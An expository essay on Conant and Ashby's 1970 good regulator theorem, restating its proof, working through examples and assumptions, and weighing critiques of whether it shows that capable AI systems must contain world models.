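# The good regulator theorem and the claim that capable AI systems must contain world models

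## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The good regulator theorem is a result about control systems, best known by the title of the paper that introduced it, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator, in this usage, is anything that responds to changing circumstances to hold some outcome steady, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, an airport control tower, or perhaps a brain.

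Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator among those that make the outcome as predictable as possible acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. This is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. The title invites the argument that an AI system that performs well must contain a model of its world, because good regulators must be models of what they regulate. New papers still use the theorem this way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. Concluding from the proven result that a trained AI contains a world model takes further steps, and whether anything supports those steps depends heavily on what "world model" means.

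### Where the theorem came from

The theorem belongs to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines (British Library, *Pioneering cybernetics*, 2016). W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, developed his ideas alongside his medical work and in 1948 completed the homeostat, an electromechanical machine that could adapt its behaviour (University of Illinois Archives, *W. Ross Ashby*). His textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describes regulation as blocking information. For example, if someone in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is failing. Ashby also showed that a regulator that actively blocks information needs a varied enough set of responses. If no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with three responses facing nine disturbances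 cannot reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than three. He added that such a regulator does best when the disturbance fully determines its response, which is close to the 1970 theorem.

By then Ashby was at the University of Illinois, and he and Roger Conant, an information engineer there, wanted a stronger result: a proof that regulation requires a model. Engineers were already modelling the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but a sceptical sponsor could always call the modelling a waste of time. A proof would answer that objection. It would also show brain researchers what the brain has to do, and so give them the basis for what Conant and Ashby called a "theoretical neurology". They thought they had succeeded, and their closing words on whether the brain models its environment are "it must".

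People who worry about AI risk have a similar hope for neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming by hand, so nobody knows in advance what goes on inside them. If capability guaranteed a world model, safety researchers would have something definite to look for. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) list safety proposals that depend on an accurate predictive model of an agent and its surroundings. These include proposals to check a plan before the agent carries it out, predict how people will respond, and define "deception" and "harm" in terms software can use. They also point out that an accurate world model could help a system plan well for goals that never came up in training, which affects what the system might be able to do. If the guarantee is false, a developer who relies on it might approve a system after inspecting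 a "model" that plays no part in what the system does.

### Policies, bits and posteriors

In this literature, the system S is the part of the world that is not under control, the regulator R responds to S, and the two jointly determine the outcome Z. In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, S covers the bird and the gun, R covers the relevant events in the hunter's brain, and Z is the result of the shot.

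A policy is a rule that gives an action for each input. A random policy gives a probability for each action instead. The remaining terms are easiest to explain with a coin.

Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign flipped. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and to 0 bits if the coin has two heads.

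Now an assistant looks under the cup and reports the face, correctly nine times out of ten. The posterior is the probability distribution over the state given what the player has observed. If the coin is fair and the report is "heads", the posterior is 90% heads and 10% tails, which has the same 0.47 bits of entropy as the biased coin. The report has cut the player's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the report and the coin, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

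With the biased coin, the same report of "heads" raises the probability of heads from 90% to almost 99%. A report of "tails" lowers it to exactly 50%, because a misreported head (0.9 × 0.1) is as likely as a correctly reported tail (0.1 × 0.9).

Some tasks require information about the world for good performance and others do not, so an observer cannot infer from performance alone that a player uses such information. With the fair coin, a player who repeats the report wins 90% of the time, while one who always calls heads wins half the time. With the biased coin, always calling heads wins 90% of the time, and using the report cannot improve on that, because even after a report of "tails", heads and tails are equally likely. Always calling heads is therefore an optimal policy for the biased coin, even though its actions share zero bits of information with the state of the world.

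### Six things "world model" can mean

Conant and Ashby were well aware that "model" was the slippery word in their title. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model. So, it seems, is a relief of Switzerland with the mountains exaggerated, and so is a subway map on which only the connections are right. They could find no natural place to stop, and they admitted that one might assert almost anything, their title included, and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They chose one definition and proved their theorem for it. Later writers have chosen others, and six senses matter for arguments about AI:

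- *Dependence*: the output is a function of the state, so that fixing the state fixes the output. A night light that is on exactly when the room is dark models the room in this sense, and so, by the letter of the definition, does a lamp that is always on.
- *Information*: the output or the memory shares bits with the state. The player who repeats the assistant's report makes calls that carry 0.53 bits about the fair coin, even though some of them are wrong.
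- *Sufficient summary*: the memory fixes the posterior. A player who hears many independent reports about the fair coin need only remember how many more of them were "heads" than "tails", because "heads, heads, tails" justifies the same 90% as a single "heads".
- *Extractable model*: an outsider can compute the dynamics of the environment from the agent's choices. If a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choices across many such dilemmas let an onlooker estimate how likely each repair step is to work.
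- *Attributed model*: an observer can consistently describe the system as having beliefs that change with its inputs. A biologist might describe a bacterium as believing that food lies ahead, provided that the supposed belief changes as the evidence would warrant.
- *Internal representation*: something inside the system corresponds to the world, and the computation uses it. A robot vacuum cleaner has one if its network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan and steers by that position.

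Dependence can exist without information, as with the lamp that is always on. Information can also exist without dependence. The player who repeats the report has information about the coin, but doesn't always make the same call for the same coin.

An attributed model can contain very little information. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can ascribe beliefs about the environment to anything that regulates successfully, and they accept that this includes a doorstop. The belief ascribed to the doorstop is that the world is somewhere within a certain set of states, and it never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose ascribed beliefs would narrow with each clue. Richens and colleagues, whose result concerns extractable models, state that it shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but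 not that the agent uses that model for planning or anything else.

An internal representation is the hardest of the six to establish. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes tests for it. There must be a simple mapping, such as a linear one, from the network's internal activity to a simplified picture of the world. If an equally simple mapping from the raw input gives the same picture, the network has learned nothing, and if the picture can be trivially read from the output, the task has forced it. The picture must also affect what the network does. The paper's example is a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they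 held it at one, the text was positive. This kind of intervention is the best evidence that a network uses a representation, though here it covers only one aspect of the output, since the neuron does not determine which character comes next.

Current machine-learning writing does little to distinguish the senses of "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and plans ahead, a world model is usually a component that predicts the next state and the reward. The term now also covers video generators that do not represent actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would restrict it to compressed models of how the physical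 world changes from state to state.

Most of these are components that engineers build on purpose, so their location is known, as Li and colleagues remark. The argument from the good regulator theorem concerns systems in which nobody deliberately built a world model. For such systems, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "implicit" world models, meaning knowledge held in a network's learned representations without a separate simulator.

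Researchers disagree about what a model should cover. Richens and colleagues reserve the term for dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the present state. A network that tracks where the chess pieces stand, but contains nothing that predicts the effect of a move, could therefore meet only Li and colleagues' definition.

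### Behaviour and structure

Two programs can read the same sequence of tic-tac-toe moves and always print the same resulting board, but compute it differently. One keeps nine cells in memory and writes an X or an O into a cell as each move arrives. The other has no such cells and looks up the whole sequence in a table, prepared in advance, that lists every legal sequence with its resulting board.

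The two programs have little in common internally. Suppose X takes the centre and then an edge in one game, the same edge and then the centre in another, and O takes the same corner in both. The games reach the same position, and the program with cells ends both in the same internal state. The lookup table has two unrelated rows that hold the same picture. Changing a cell halfway through a game changes the later boards to match, but the table has no single entry that would allow the same change.

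A behavioural claim is about which outputs follow which inputs, while a structural claim is about how the program gets from one to the other. Every behavioural claim that is true of one of these programs is true of the other, so no theorem with a purely behavioural conclusion can distinguish them. Li and colleagues, who use a tic-tac-toe lookup table as their own example, think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. They add that the distinction matters because the dispute is often about whether good results will carry over to cases outside the test. A table that covers only the tested sequences has no output for a new one, while the program with cells can process it as it did the others.

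This distinction explains much of the trouble with the 1970 paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that the 1970 proof shows at most that a good regulator is *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, which does not imply that the regulator reconstructs anything internally. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same distinction about the classical theory of decisions under uncertainty, which shows that an optimal agent *can* work from a running estimate of the world's state, but not that it must.

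Dependence and extractable models are behavioural, while sufficient summaries and internal representations are structural, though a sufficient summary constrains only what the memory holds, not how the system encodes it. Information is behavioural if the bits are in the output and structural if they are in the memory. Attributed models don't fit neatly into either category, because Virgo and colleagues attach beliefs to the system's internal states but insist that the choice of beliefs is partly the observer's, so another observer might choose differently.

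To judge an argument from the good regulator theorem or one of its successors, a reader can therefore ask four questions in order: what the theorem proves, in which sense of "model" and whether the argument needs that sense, under which conditions the proof holds, and whether the AI system in question meets those conditions. This order saves work because a failure at an early question makes the later ones unnecessary. For example, if a theorem proves only dependence, and the argument needs an internal representation that a safety team could find and read, then no evidence about how well the system performs can make the theorem support the argument.

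## What the 1970 theorem states and how it is proved

Conant and Ashby prove their theorem for a single round of regulation, with one state, one action and one outcome. They do not model time, learning or what goes on inside the regulator. Their proof is short, and one fact about entropy makes an even shorter one possible.

### The set-up

The mathematics has four parts:

- A probability distribution p(S) gives the frequency of each state of the system.
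- A policy p(R|S) gives the probability of each action in each state. This is the only part that a designer can choose.
- A fixed map, written ψ, gives the outcome for each combination of action and state, so that Z = ψ(R, S).
- The entropy H(Z) measures success. A policy is optimal if no other policy makes H(Z) lower.

The probability of an outcome z is the sum of p(s) times p(r|s) over every pair of a state s and an action r that leads to z. H(Z) is the entropy of this distribution of outcomes.

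Conant and Ashby consider other measures of success before settling on entropy. They begin with a set G of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit the pheasant, and count a regulator as good if every outcome falls in G. They then consider the root-mean-square size of the error, which requires outcomes on a numerical scale. They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. But entropy depends on how the probability is spread, not on which outcomes receive it. If the only outcomes are a hit and a miss, a hunter who misses every bird has an outcome entropy of zero and so counts as an optimal regulator.

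The proof also changes what the regulator responds to. In the paper's opening sections, disturbances such as the wind and the bird's angle of flight affect both the system and the regulator, and the regulator acts on what it receives from them. The proof omits the disturbances and makes the regulator's action depend directly on S. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that this is a different problem from the one the paper describes, because it gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby consider the omission an advantage, since leaving the regulator's inputs out of the proof leaves open how they are arranged. The algebra does need only p(R|S), but Wentworth's objection stands, because a designer can choose p(R|S) freely only if the regulator can distinguish every state from every other.

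### The statement

Conant and Ashby write that "the simplest optimal regulator" of a system "produces events R which are related to the events S by a mapping", which they call h.

Among the policies that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones always take the same action in the same state. Every p(r|s) is then 0 or 1, so the policy is a lookup table with one action for each state. Whether such a table counts as a "model" is a separate question. Most of the proof uses only optimality, and the last step uses the simplicity requirement.

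### The proof in the paper

The main step is a lemma: an optimal policy never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

Suppose an optimal policy did allow two different outcomes in the same state s, with action r₁ sometimes leading to z₁ and action r₂ sometimes leading to z₂. Let z₁ be the outcome that is at least as likely as the other over all states together. Making r₁ slightly more frequent in state s, and r₂ slightly less, moves a little probability from z₂ to z₁ and leaves every other outcome's probability unchanged. If a and b are the probabilities of z₁ and z₂, entropy changes at a rate of log₂(b/a) as the probability moves, which is negative as soon as a exceeds b. The altered policy therefore has lower entropy, so the original was not optimal.

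For example, suppose there are three equally likely states. In s₁, action r₁ leads to z₁ and action r₂ leads to z₃. In s₂ and s₃, the regulator always produces z₁. If it chooses r₁ and r₂ with equal probability in s₁, then z₁ has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 and z₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Since z₁ is more likely than z₃, choosing r₁ more often lowers the entropy. If the regulator chooses r₁ 90% of the time in s₁, the entropy falls to 0.21 bits, and if it always chooses r₁, the entropy is 0.

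The lemma still allows some randomness. Suppose that in s₂ both r₂ and r₃ lead to z₁. A regulator that tosses a coin between them still produces z₁ every time, so its outcome entropy is still 0, the minimum. Conant and Ashby remove this randomness by appealing to simplicity. In each state they keep one of the actions the policy uses, give it a probability of 1, and drop the others. By the lemma, all of these actions lead to the same outcome, so the entropy does not change, and the policy becomes a mapping from states to actions. They call this policy the simplest "in an obvious sense" but do not define simplicity further. They accept that other regulators can do just as well, but describe those as "unnecessarily complex".

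A regulator that follows a strict rule can still look random in p(R|S). Suppose it gives r₂ on weekdays and r₃ at weekends. If S contains nothing about the day of the week, p(R|S) only gives r₂ a probability of five in seven. The last step of the proof therefore also removes any response to facts outside S, however orderly.

### A shorter proof

Entropy is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. For example, tossing a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits, and so does tossing a coin with two tails. Picking one of these coins at random and tossing it gives heads half the time, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit.

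The theorem follows in three steps:

1. Following a random policy is equivalent to picking a lookup table at random. Before the round begins, draw an action for every state, using the policy's own probabilities, and write the actions down. Then follow the table. A policy that tosses a fair coin in each of two states, for instance, is an equal mixture of four tables. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use the same device in a very similar set-up: they represent any noisy channel as a randomly selected deterministic one, with a transition matrix of zeros and ones.
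2. The outcome distribution p(Z) is linear in the policy. The random policy's outcome distribution is therefore the average of the tables' outcome distributions, weighted by the chance of picking each table.
3. By concavity, the entropy of that average is at least as high as the average of the tables' entropies, and this in turn is at least as high as the entropy of the best table.

So some lookup table does at least as well as any random policy.

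The argument also has a geometric form. With one state and two actions, the possible policies form a line segment from "always r₁" to "always r₂". If the actions lead to different outcomes, entropy forms an arch over this segment and is lowest at one of the ends. With two states, the policies form a square with a lookup table at each corner, and with more states and actions they form a higher-dimensional solid. The set of policies is always convex (a mixture of two policies is also a policy), and a concave function such as entropy reaches its minimum over such a set at a corner.

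The lemma also follows, because entropy is *strictly* concave. If a policy mixes two actions that lead to different outcomes in a state that actually occurs, the mixture contains tables with different outcome distributions. Its outcome entropy is therefore strictly higher than the average entropy of those tables, and so higher than the entropy of the best table.

The proof relies only on the fact that choosing actions at random cannot make an outcome more predictable. It uses no property of regulators, brains or environments, and it barely depends on the choice of entropy as the measure. The variance of a numerical outcome is also concave in the policy, and the probability of landing in the good set G is linear in it, so a lookup table is always among the best policies by those measures too. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026) reaches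 the same conclusion in a much more general setting, where players move a distribution around a set of states over many rounds. A single player trying to keep the entropy low in that setting never needs to randomise if moves have deterministic results.

The online commentary *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* fairly calls the result "correct but trivial", but it wrongly treats entropy as something to minimise separately in each state. Once the state and the action are fixed, only one outcome is possible, so the entropy is zero whichever action is chosen, and every lookup table would count as optimal. Entropy is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes across all the states, which makes finding the best table much harder than proving that one exists.

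### Why the best regulator depends on p(S)

A canteen cook receives a delivery of either leeks, lentils or chicken each morning. Leeks can become soup or a pie, lentils soup or a curry, and chicken a pie or a curry. The cook wants the dish of the day to be as predictable as possible.

No dish suits all three deliveries, so the entropy cannot be zero. There are eight possible lookup tables. In six of them two deliveries share a dish, and in the other two every delivery gets a different dish. The outcome entropies, in bits, depend on how often each delivery comes:

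| Deliveries that share a dish | Leeks 50%, lentils 30%, chicken 20% | Leeks 20%, lentils 30%, chicken 50% | One third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeks and lentils (soup) | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Leeks and chicken (pie) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Lentils and chicken (curry) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| None | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.58 |

When half the deliveries are leeks, the cook should turn the lentils into soup, because soup then appears on 80% of days. When half the deliveries are chicken, the cook should turn the lentils into curry instead. In both cases lentils arrive on 30% of days and allow the same two dishes, and only the frequencies of the other deliveries differ.

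A change in p(S) can change the best policy as well as the amount of entropy left over, as the canteen example shows. Conant and Ashby note in their closing comments on the theorem that the mapping h will change as p(S) changes, so they apply the theorem to a drifting system only over periods in which p(S) is roughly constant.

The change in h can be sudden even when the drift is slow. Suppose lentils stay at 30% while leeks gradually rise from 20% to 50% and chicken falls to match. The best dish to share is curry until leeks reach 30%, then pie until they reach 40%, and soup after that. While the shared dish is pie, what the cook does with the lentils makes no difference.

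A cook who wanted the highest average rating from diners could pick the better-liked dish for each delivery and ignore how often the others come. This does not work for minimising entropy, because the choice for one delivery can affect the best choice for another. Wentworth makes this point in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* about regulators with limited information, and the canteen example shows that it also holds when the regulator sees everything.

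### Ties between optimal policies

With equally likely deliveries, all six tables that have a shared dish tie at 0.92 bits, and each gives a different distribution over dishes. This conflicts with the 1970 proof's assumption that every optimal policy leads to the same p(Z). Conant and Ashby say that considering other cases would merely complicate the proof, and Wentworth keeps the assumption to save work.

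The assumption can fail even when the frequencies differ. If leeks come up 50% of the time and chicken 20%, the cook can turn the chicken into either pie or curry, and the entropy is 0.72 bits either way.

The theorem still holds in all of these cases, because the lemma compares an optimal policy with a slightly altered version of itself, and that comparison does not depend on whether other optimal policies exist. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay that extends the result, therefore correctly calls the uniqueness assumption unnecessary.

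When two policies give the same entropy, mixing them can raise it. Suppose the deliveries are equally likely and the cook always makes soup from leeks and from lentils. The entropy is 0.92 bits if the cook always turns chicken into pie, and the same if the cook always turns it into curry. But if the cook tosses a coin between pie and curry each time chicken arrives, the entropy rises to 1.25 bits.

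This result depends on when the entropy is calculated. Conant and Ashby average over a random choice before calculating the entropy. Krishna and colleagues distinguish this from calculating the entropy for each possible choice and then averaging the results. Suppose the cook tosses the coin once, at the start of the year, and pins the result to the canteen door. Diners then face 0.92 bits of uncertainty whichever way the coin landed, so the toss has not increased their uncertainty. If success is measured by this second kind of average, a lookup table is still among the best policies, but the lemma is false, because an optimal policy can now mix actions with different outcomes.

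### Finding the best table

Conant and Ashby conclude from their theorem that anyone looking for the best regulator need only search among the mappings from S to R. This reduces an infinite number of policies to a finite number of tables. But 20 states with two actions in each already give more than a million tables, and the number doubles with every further state.

Krishna and colleagues prove that minimising entropy is NP-hard even for a single player whose moves have deterministic results. No algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same is true of getting within a certain fixed distance of the minimum.

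Approximate methods do exist. *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2010) analyses minimum entropy set cover, the task of assigning each element to a set that contains it so that the resulting distribution over sets has the lowest possible entropy. This is exactly the regulator's task if the elements are equally likely states and each set contains the states from which a particular outcome is possible. A greedy method finds the outcome that is possible from the most states, assigns all of those states to it, and repeats with the remaining states. The resulting entropy is at most about 1.44 bits above the minimum.

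That guarantee is useful when there are thousands of possible outcomes, but it is worthless in the canteen, where the worst table is only two-thirds of a bit above the best when all deliveries are equally likely.

The theorem helps with this search only by ruling out random policies. Both good and bad regulators can be lookup tables, and the proof does not show which table is the good one.

### What the proof assumes

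The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- *Full sight of the state.* The regulator must be able to respond differently to every state. If the state is a string of ten bits and the regulator can see only five of them, the theorem does not apply, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out before proving a version that does. The regulator must also respond to S and not to the outcome that its own action is about to produce. An ordinary thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the very thing it controls, and a commenter on that essay places thermostats outside the theorem's scope. Conant and Ashby do discuss regulators that react to errors. A cow's brain, for example, can raise heat production after the blood has cooled, although the skin normally detects an icy wind before that happens. They maintain that the theorem covers both kinds of regulation, but this is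 true only if whatever the regulator senses is enough to identify the state.

- *Deterministic outcomes.* The state and the action must leave nothing to chance. An oven that burns one pie in ten, unpredictably, breaks this assumption. One could count the oven's behaviour as part of S, but then, as Wentworth notes of this manoeuvre, the regulator no longer has full sight of S, unless the cook knows in advance which pies will burn. Fortunately, the concavity proof does not need the assumption. When outcomes are partly random, p(Z) is still linear in the policy, so some lookup table is still optimal. The lemma becomes slightly weaker: an optimal policy can mix two actions in the same state only if they lead to the same *distribution* over outcomes.

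- *Exact optimality.* The lemma applies to policies with the lowest possible entropy, and the 1970 paper proves nothing about policies that merely come close. In the example with three equally likely states, a regulator that gives the wrong action in s₁ one time in a hundred has an outcome entropy of about 0.03 bits. By most standards that is excellent regulation, but its action in s₁ is still random, so the theorem does not apply to it.

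- *Simplicity as the absence of needless randomness.* Without this assumption, the proof establishes only that at least one optimal regulator is a lookup table, and others may not be. The assumption has nothing to do with size or economy. A table with a million different entries counts as simple, while a two-line program that tosses a coin between two equally good actions does not.

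## Checking what counts as a model in the theorem

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of a system if the regulator's actions are a function of the system's state. Less formally, they describe the regulator's actions as "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". Two everyday devices meet this definition, although few people would call either a model.

### A floating jetty and a one-button dishwasher

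A floating jetty rises and falls with the tide, so the step from the jetty to the deck of a moored boat stays the same height. Here S is the water level, R is the height of the jetty and Z is the height of the step. Z never varies, so its entropy is zero and the jetty is an optimal regulator. The jetty also meets the simplicity condition, because a given water level always produces the same jetty height, so it is a model of the tide in the theorem's sense.

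A printed tide table is a model of the tide in the ordinary sense, since a sailor can use it to find the water level at noon next Thursday. The jetty can't be used to predict the water level. It just copies its input, and no part of it corresponds to the moon, the sun, the shape of the coast or the weather, which the tides depend on. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth makes the general point that a regulator that returns exactly what it receives would count as a model of the system, however complex the system is.

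Another example is a dishwasher with a single long, hot cycle that cleans any load. S is how dirty the dishes are, R is the cycle and Z is the state of the dishes afterwards. The dishes always come out clean, so the entropy of Z is again zero. The action is the same for every state, which still makes it a function of the state. By the 1970 definition, the dishwasher is therefore a model of the dirty dishes, even though it would run the same cycle on clean ones.

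The jetty needs a different height for each water level, so if the level has eight equally likely values, the height carries all 3 bits of information about it. The dishwasher can use one cycle for every load, so its cycle carries zero bits about the dishes. Both devices are optimal and simple in the required sense, so the theorem sets no minimum on how much a good regulator's actions reveal about the system. That amount depends on the map ψ from actions and states to outcomes.

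Alfred Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), does not think it sensible to describe regulators like the dishwasher as models. Virgo and colleagues point to more elaborate cases from Artificial Life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and simple robots. It has produced many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. They argue that any theorem linking good regulation to models has to account for such agents.

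People who cite the theorem often overlook this. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, a philosophy paper, describes a guide for new robotics students that cites the theorem and a related result from control theory as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. But a learning algorithm that settled on the dishwasher's single cycle would have learned an optimal policy, and its only "model" would be a constant.

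### "Isomorphic" in the abstract, a mapping in the proof

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Two structures are isomorphic if their elements pair off one to one in a way that preserves the relations between them. For example, a chess game on a wooden board is isomorphic with the same game on a screen because every piece has exactly one counterpart and every legal move on one board matches a legal move on the other.

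The theorem provides only a mapping from S to R, which need not be reversible. In the canteen, where the cook's action is the choice of a dish, the best lookup table assigns the same dish to two of the deliveries, so a diner who is served soup may be unable to tell whether leeks or lentils arrived that morning. The one-to-one tables perform worst, so the claim in the abstract is false even in the paper's own set-up.

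A mapping need not preserve any structure either. Before stating the theorem, Conant and Ashby survey several definitions of similarity. A strict one, for machines, requires corresponding inputs to take the two machines through corresponding internal states to corresponding outputs. A mechanical tide predictor, which adds up the effects of the moon and sun with gears and pulleys, comes fairly close to meeting this definition. The floating jetty does not, since it moves only when the water moves it. The proof could not establish anything so strict, because it covers a single round and so contains no sequence of states for a regulator to follow.

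The paper loosens its definition of isomorphism in stages. The last stage, equation (8), requires only that ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i, where σ gives the system's response to the input, ρ gives the regulator's, and h is the mapping. Conant and Ashby call this a type of isomorphism, but if A is isomorphic with B, then B must also be isomorphic with A. Under equation (8), the dishwasher is isomorphic with the dishes but not the reverse, because no mapping can turn one unvarying cycle back into different amounts of dirt.

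The online commentary *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) also objects to the word, but gives the wrong reason. It says the relation is not transitive, where transitive means that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. The relation in equation (8) is transitive, because a function of a function is still a function, but it is not symmetric.

Conant and Ashby's survey includes a stronger notion, a pair of black boxes in which the second takes the first one's output and returns the original input. They also call this an isomorphism, and the term fits better here because such a decoder exists only if no information has been lost. After the proof, they state their claim more carefully than in the abstract, writing that if the regulator and the system share an input, the regulator must be "a homo- or isomorphism" of the system. A homomorphism can merge elements, and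 the dishwasher merges all of them, so this version is at least compatible with the theorem.

### The change of problem

In the proof, the regulator receives the state S itself instead of the disturbances D that the paper starts with. Wentworth objects to this switch, and a different kind of jetty helps explain why.

Suppose a harbour has a jetty on motorised legs. Its controller has no sensor in the water, but it receives the date, the time and the air pressure, which together fix the water level. To keep the jetty at a constant height above the water, the controller has to turn these inputs into the right leg height. Many combinations of date, time and pressure give the same water level, and an optimal controller must set the same leg height for all of them. Anyone could use this controller as a tide table by entering a future date and time with the forecast pressure and reading off the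 height. It is natural to expect a model here, and this is the problem that Conant and Ashby describe at the start of their paper.

The regulator in their proof, however, is like the floating jetty. The jetty's input is the water level itself, so it doesn't have to work anything out. "The action is a function of the state" means only that the regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

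The switch doesn't make the theorem false. In the paper's formulas D determines S, so a regulator that fully observes D can reach the same minimum entropy as one that fully observes S. Wentworth shows that the theorem also holds for the original problem if the regulator's input determines the state, and suspects that this is what Conant and Ashby meant to prove. This conclusion is more interesting because the regulator's action is a function of a state it never receives. The regulator behaves exactly like one that first works out the state and then acts on it.

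This is still only a behavioural claim, as Harwood notes of the theorem and its close variants in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). The motorised jetty's controller could be an enormous table with a height for every combination of date, time and pressure. Restoring the original problem does not exclude the dishwasher either, because it would run the same cycle if its input were last night's menu instead of the dishes.

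### Why the theorem needs the simplicity condition

For the motorised jetty, optimality alone makes the action a function of the state, because only one height gives the usual step at each water level. When several actions are equally good, optimality alone does not guarantee this. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* claims instead that the result holds for every optimal regulator, and that it therefore does not matter what Conant and Ashby meant by "simplest".

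The canteen is another counterexample, like the regulator that changes its action at weekends. Suppose the cook makes soup in a red pot when the leeks come from a northern farm and in a blue pot when they come from a southern one. The colour of the pot doesn't affect the entropy, but if the state is just "leeks", the cook's action is not a function of the state.

The commentary is wrong that an optimal action can depend on the disturbance only through the state. The state determines the set of optimal actions, which for leeks contains both pots, but the cook's choice from that set can depend on the farm, the weather or anything else the cook notices.

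In the commentary's example, there are ten possible disturbances and two equally good actions for each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal regulators. If the ten disturbances produce only five different states, only 2⁵ = 32 of those regulators are functions of the state, and the simplicity condition has to exclude the other 992.

The word "every" in the paper's title is therefore wrong even under the paper's own definition of a model, as Virgo and colleagues also point out.

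### What the critics add

The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper in 2016 and got stuck. In *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on his blog Azimuth, he complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not clearly state their hypotheses or their conclusion. He guessed at the core of the theorem and proved his own version.

If a professional mathematician could not recover the theorem's statement, a high citation count is poor evidence that the people citing the theorem have checked it. Harwood counted more than 1,700 citations by 2024 but found no explanation of the theorem in control theory textbooks, though the search was not exhaustive. Someone asked for a rigorous proof on a question-and-answer site, and nobody had replied after five years.

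Wentworth had no such trouble with the proof and objects mainly to how the paper presents its result, saying it has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about them. Wentworth writes that the claim that good regulators must make models is false in that sense.

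*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result correct but trivial and suggests two things the claim might have been meant to convey: either the regulator uses the state to compute its action, or an observer who knows ψ can recover the state from the action. It points out that neither has to be true of an optimal regulator, and neither is true of the dishwasher. The floating jetty meets both conditions but is still not a model in the ordinary sense, so even a proof of both claims would not have justified the original paper's title.

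The verdict of triviality has some support at the University of Illinois, where Ashby and Conant worked. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student there describes asking a friend and a teacher about the related result from control theory. Neither recognised it, and the teacher called it trivial after hearing an explanation. The student admits that two people are a small sample. A reply, evidently by Wentworth since it mentions "my own version", fully endorses the student's view of the 1970 theorem and partly endorses it for the repaired one.

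Harwood is kinder, calling the result a neat theorem about random variables and entropy that has little to do with models. Harwood grants only that dependence on the state may be necessary for modelling it, but not sufficient. Even this seems too generous. A cook who knows exactly what has arrived, and can predict what each recipe will produce, might still toss a coin to choose between the red pot and the blue one. This cook models the kitchen in any ordinary sense, but the cook's actions are not a function of the state.

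### What Conant and Ashby concede

The body of the 1970 paper is more careful than its title. Conant and Ashby admit that a choice of definitions can easily make a title true, warn in the introduction that their conclusion needs qualifications, and state after the proof that some optimal regulators are not models. The theorem is true when read with its definition, so it would be unfair to accuse Conant and Ashby of hiding its limits.

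However, their discussion section returns to the ordinary meaning of "model". They conclude that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that wherever regulation succeeds, someone must have built a sufficiently similar model, either deliberately or while improving the regulator. Here they mean the kind of model an engineer makes of the traffic around an airport. But people can make a jetty float without modelling the tide. The theorem doesn't help an engineer justify a modelling budget, because it only supports choosing a regulator whose actions don't vary needlessly.

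Conant and Ashby's hopes for brain research have the same problem. They wanted a proof that would predict "modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek", but their theorem predicts only that the same state always leads to the same action. A neuroscientist could check this by observing behaviour, without examining the brain.

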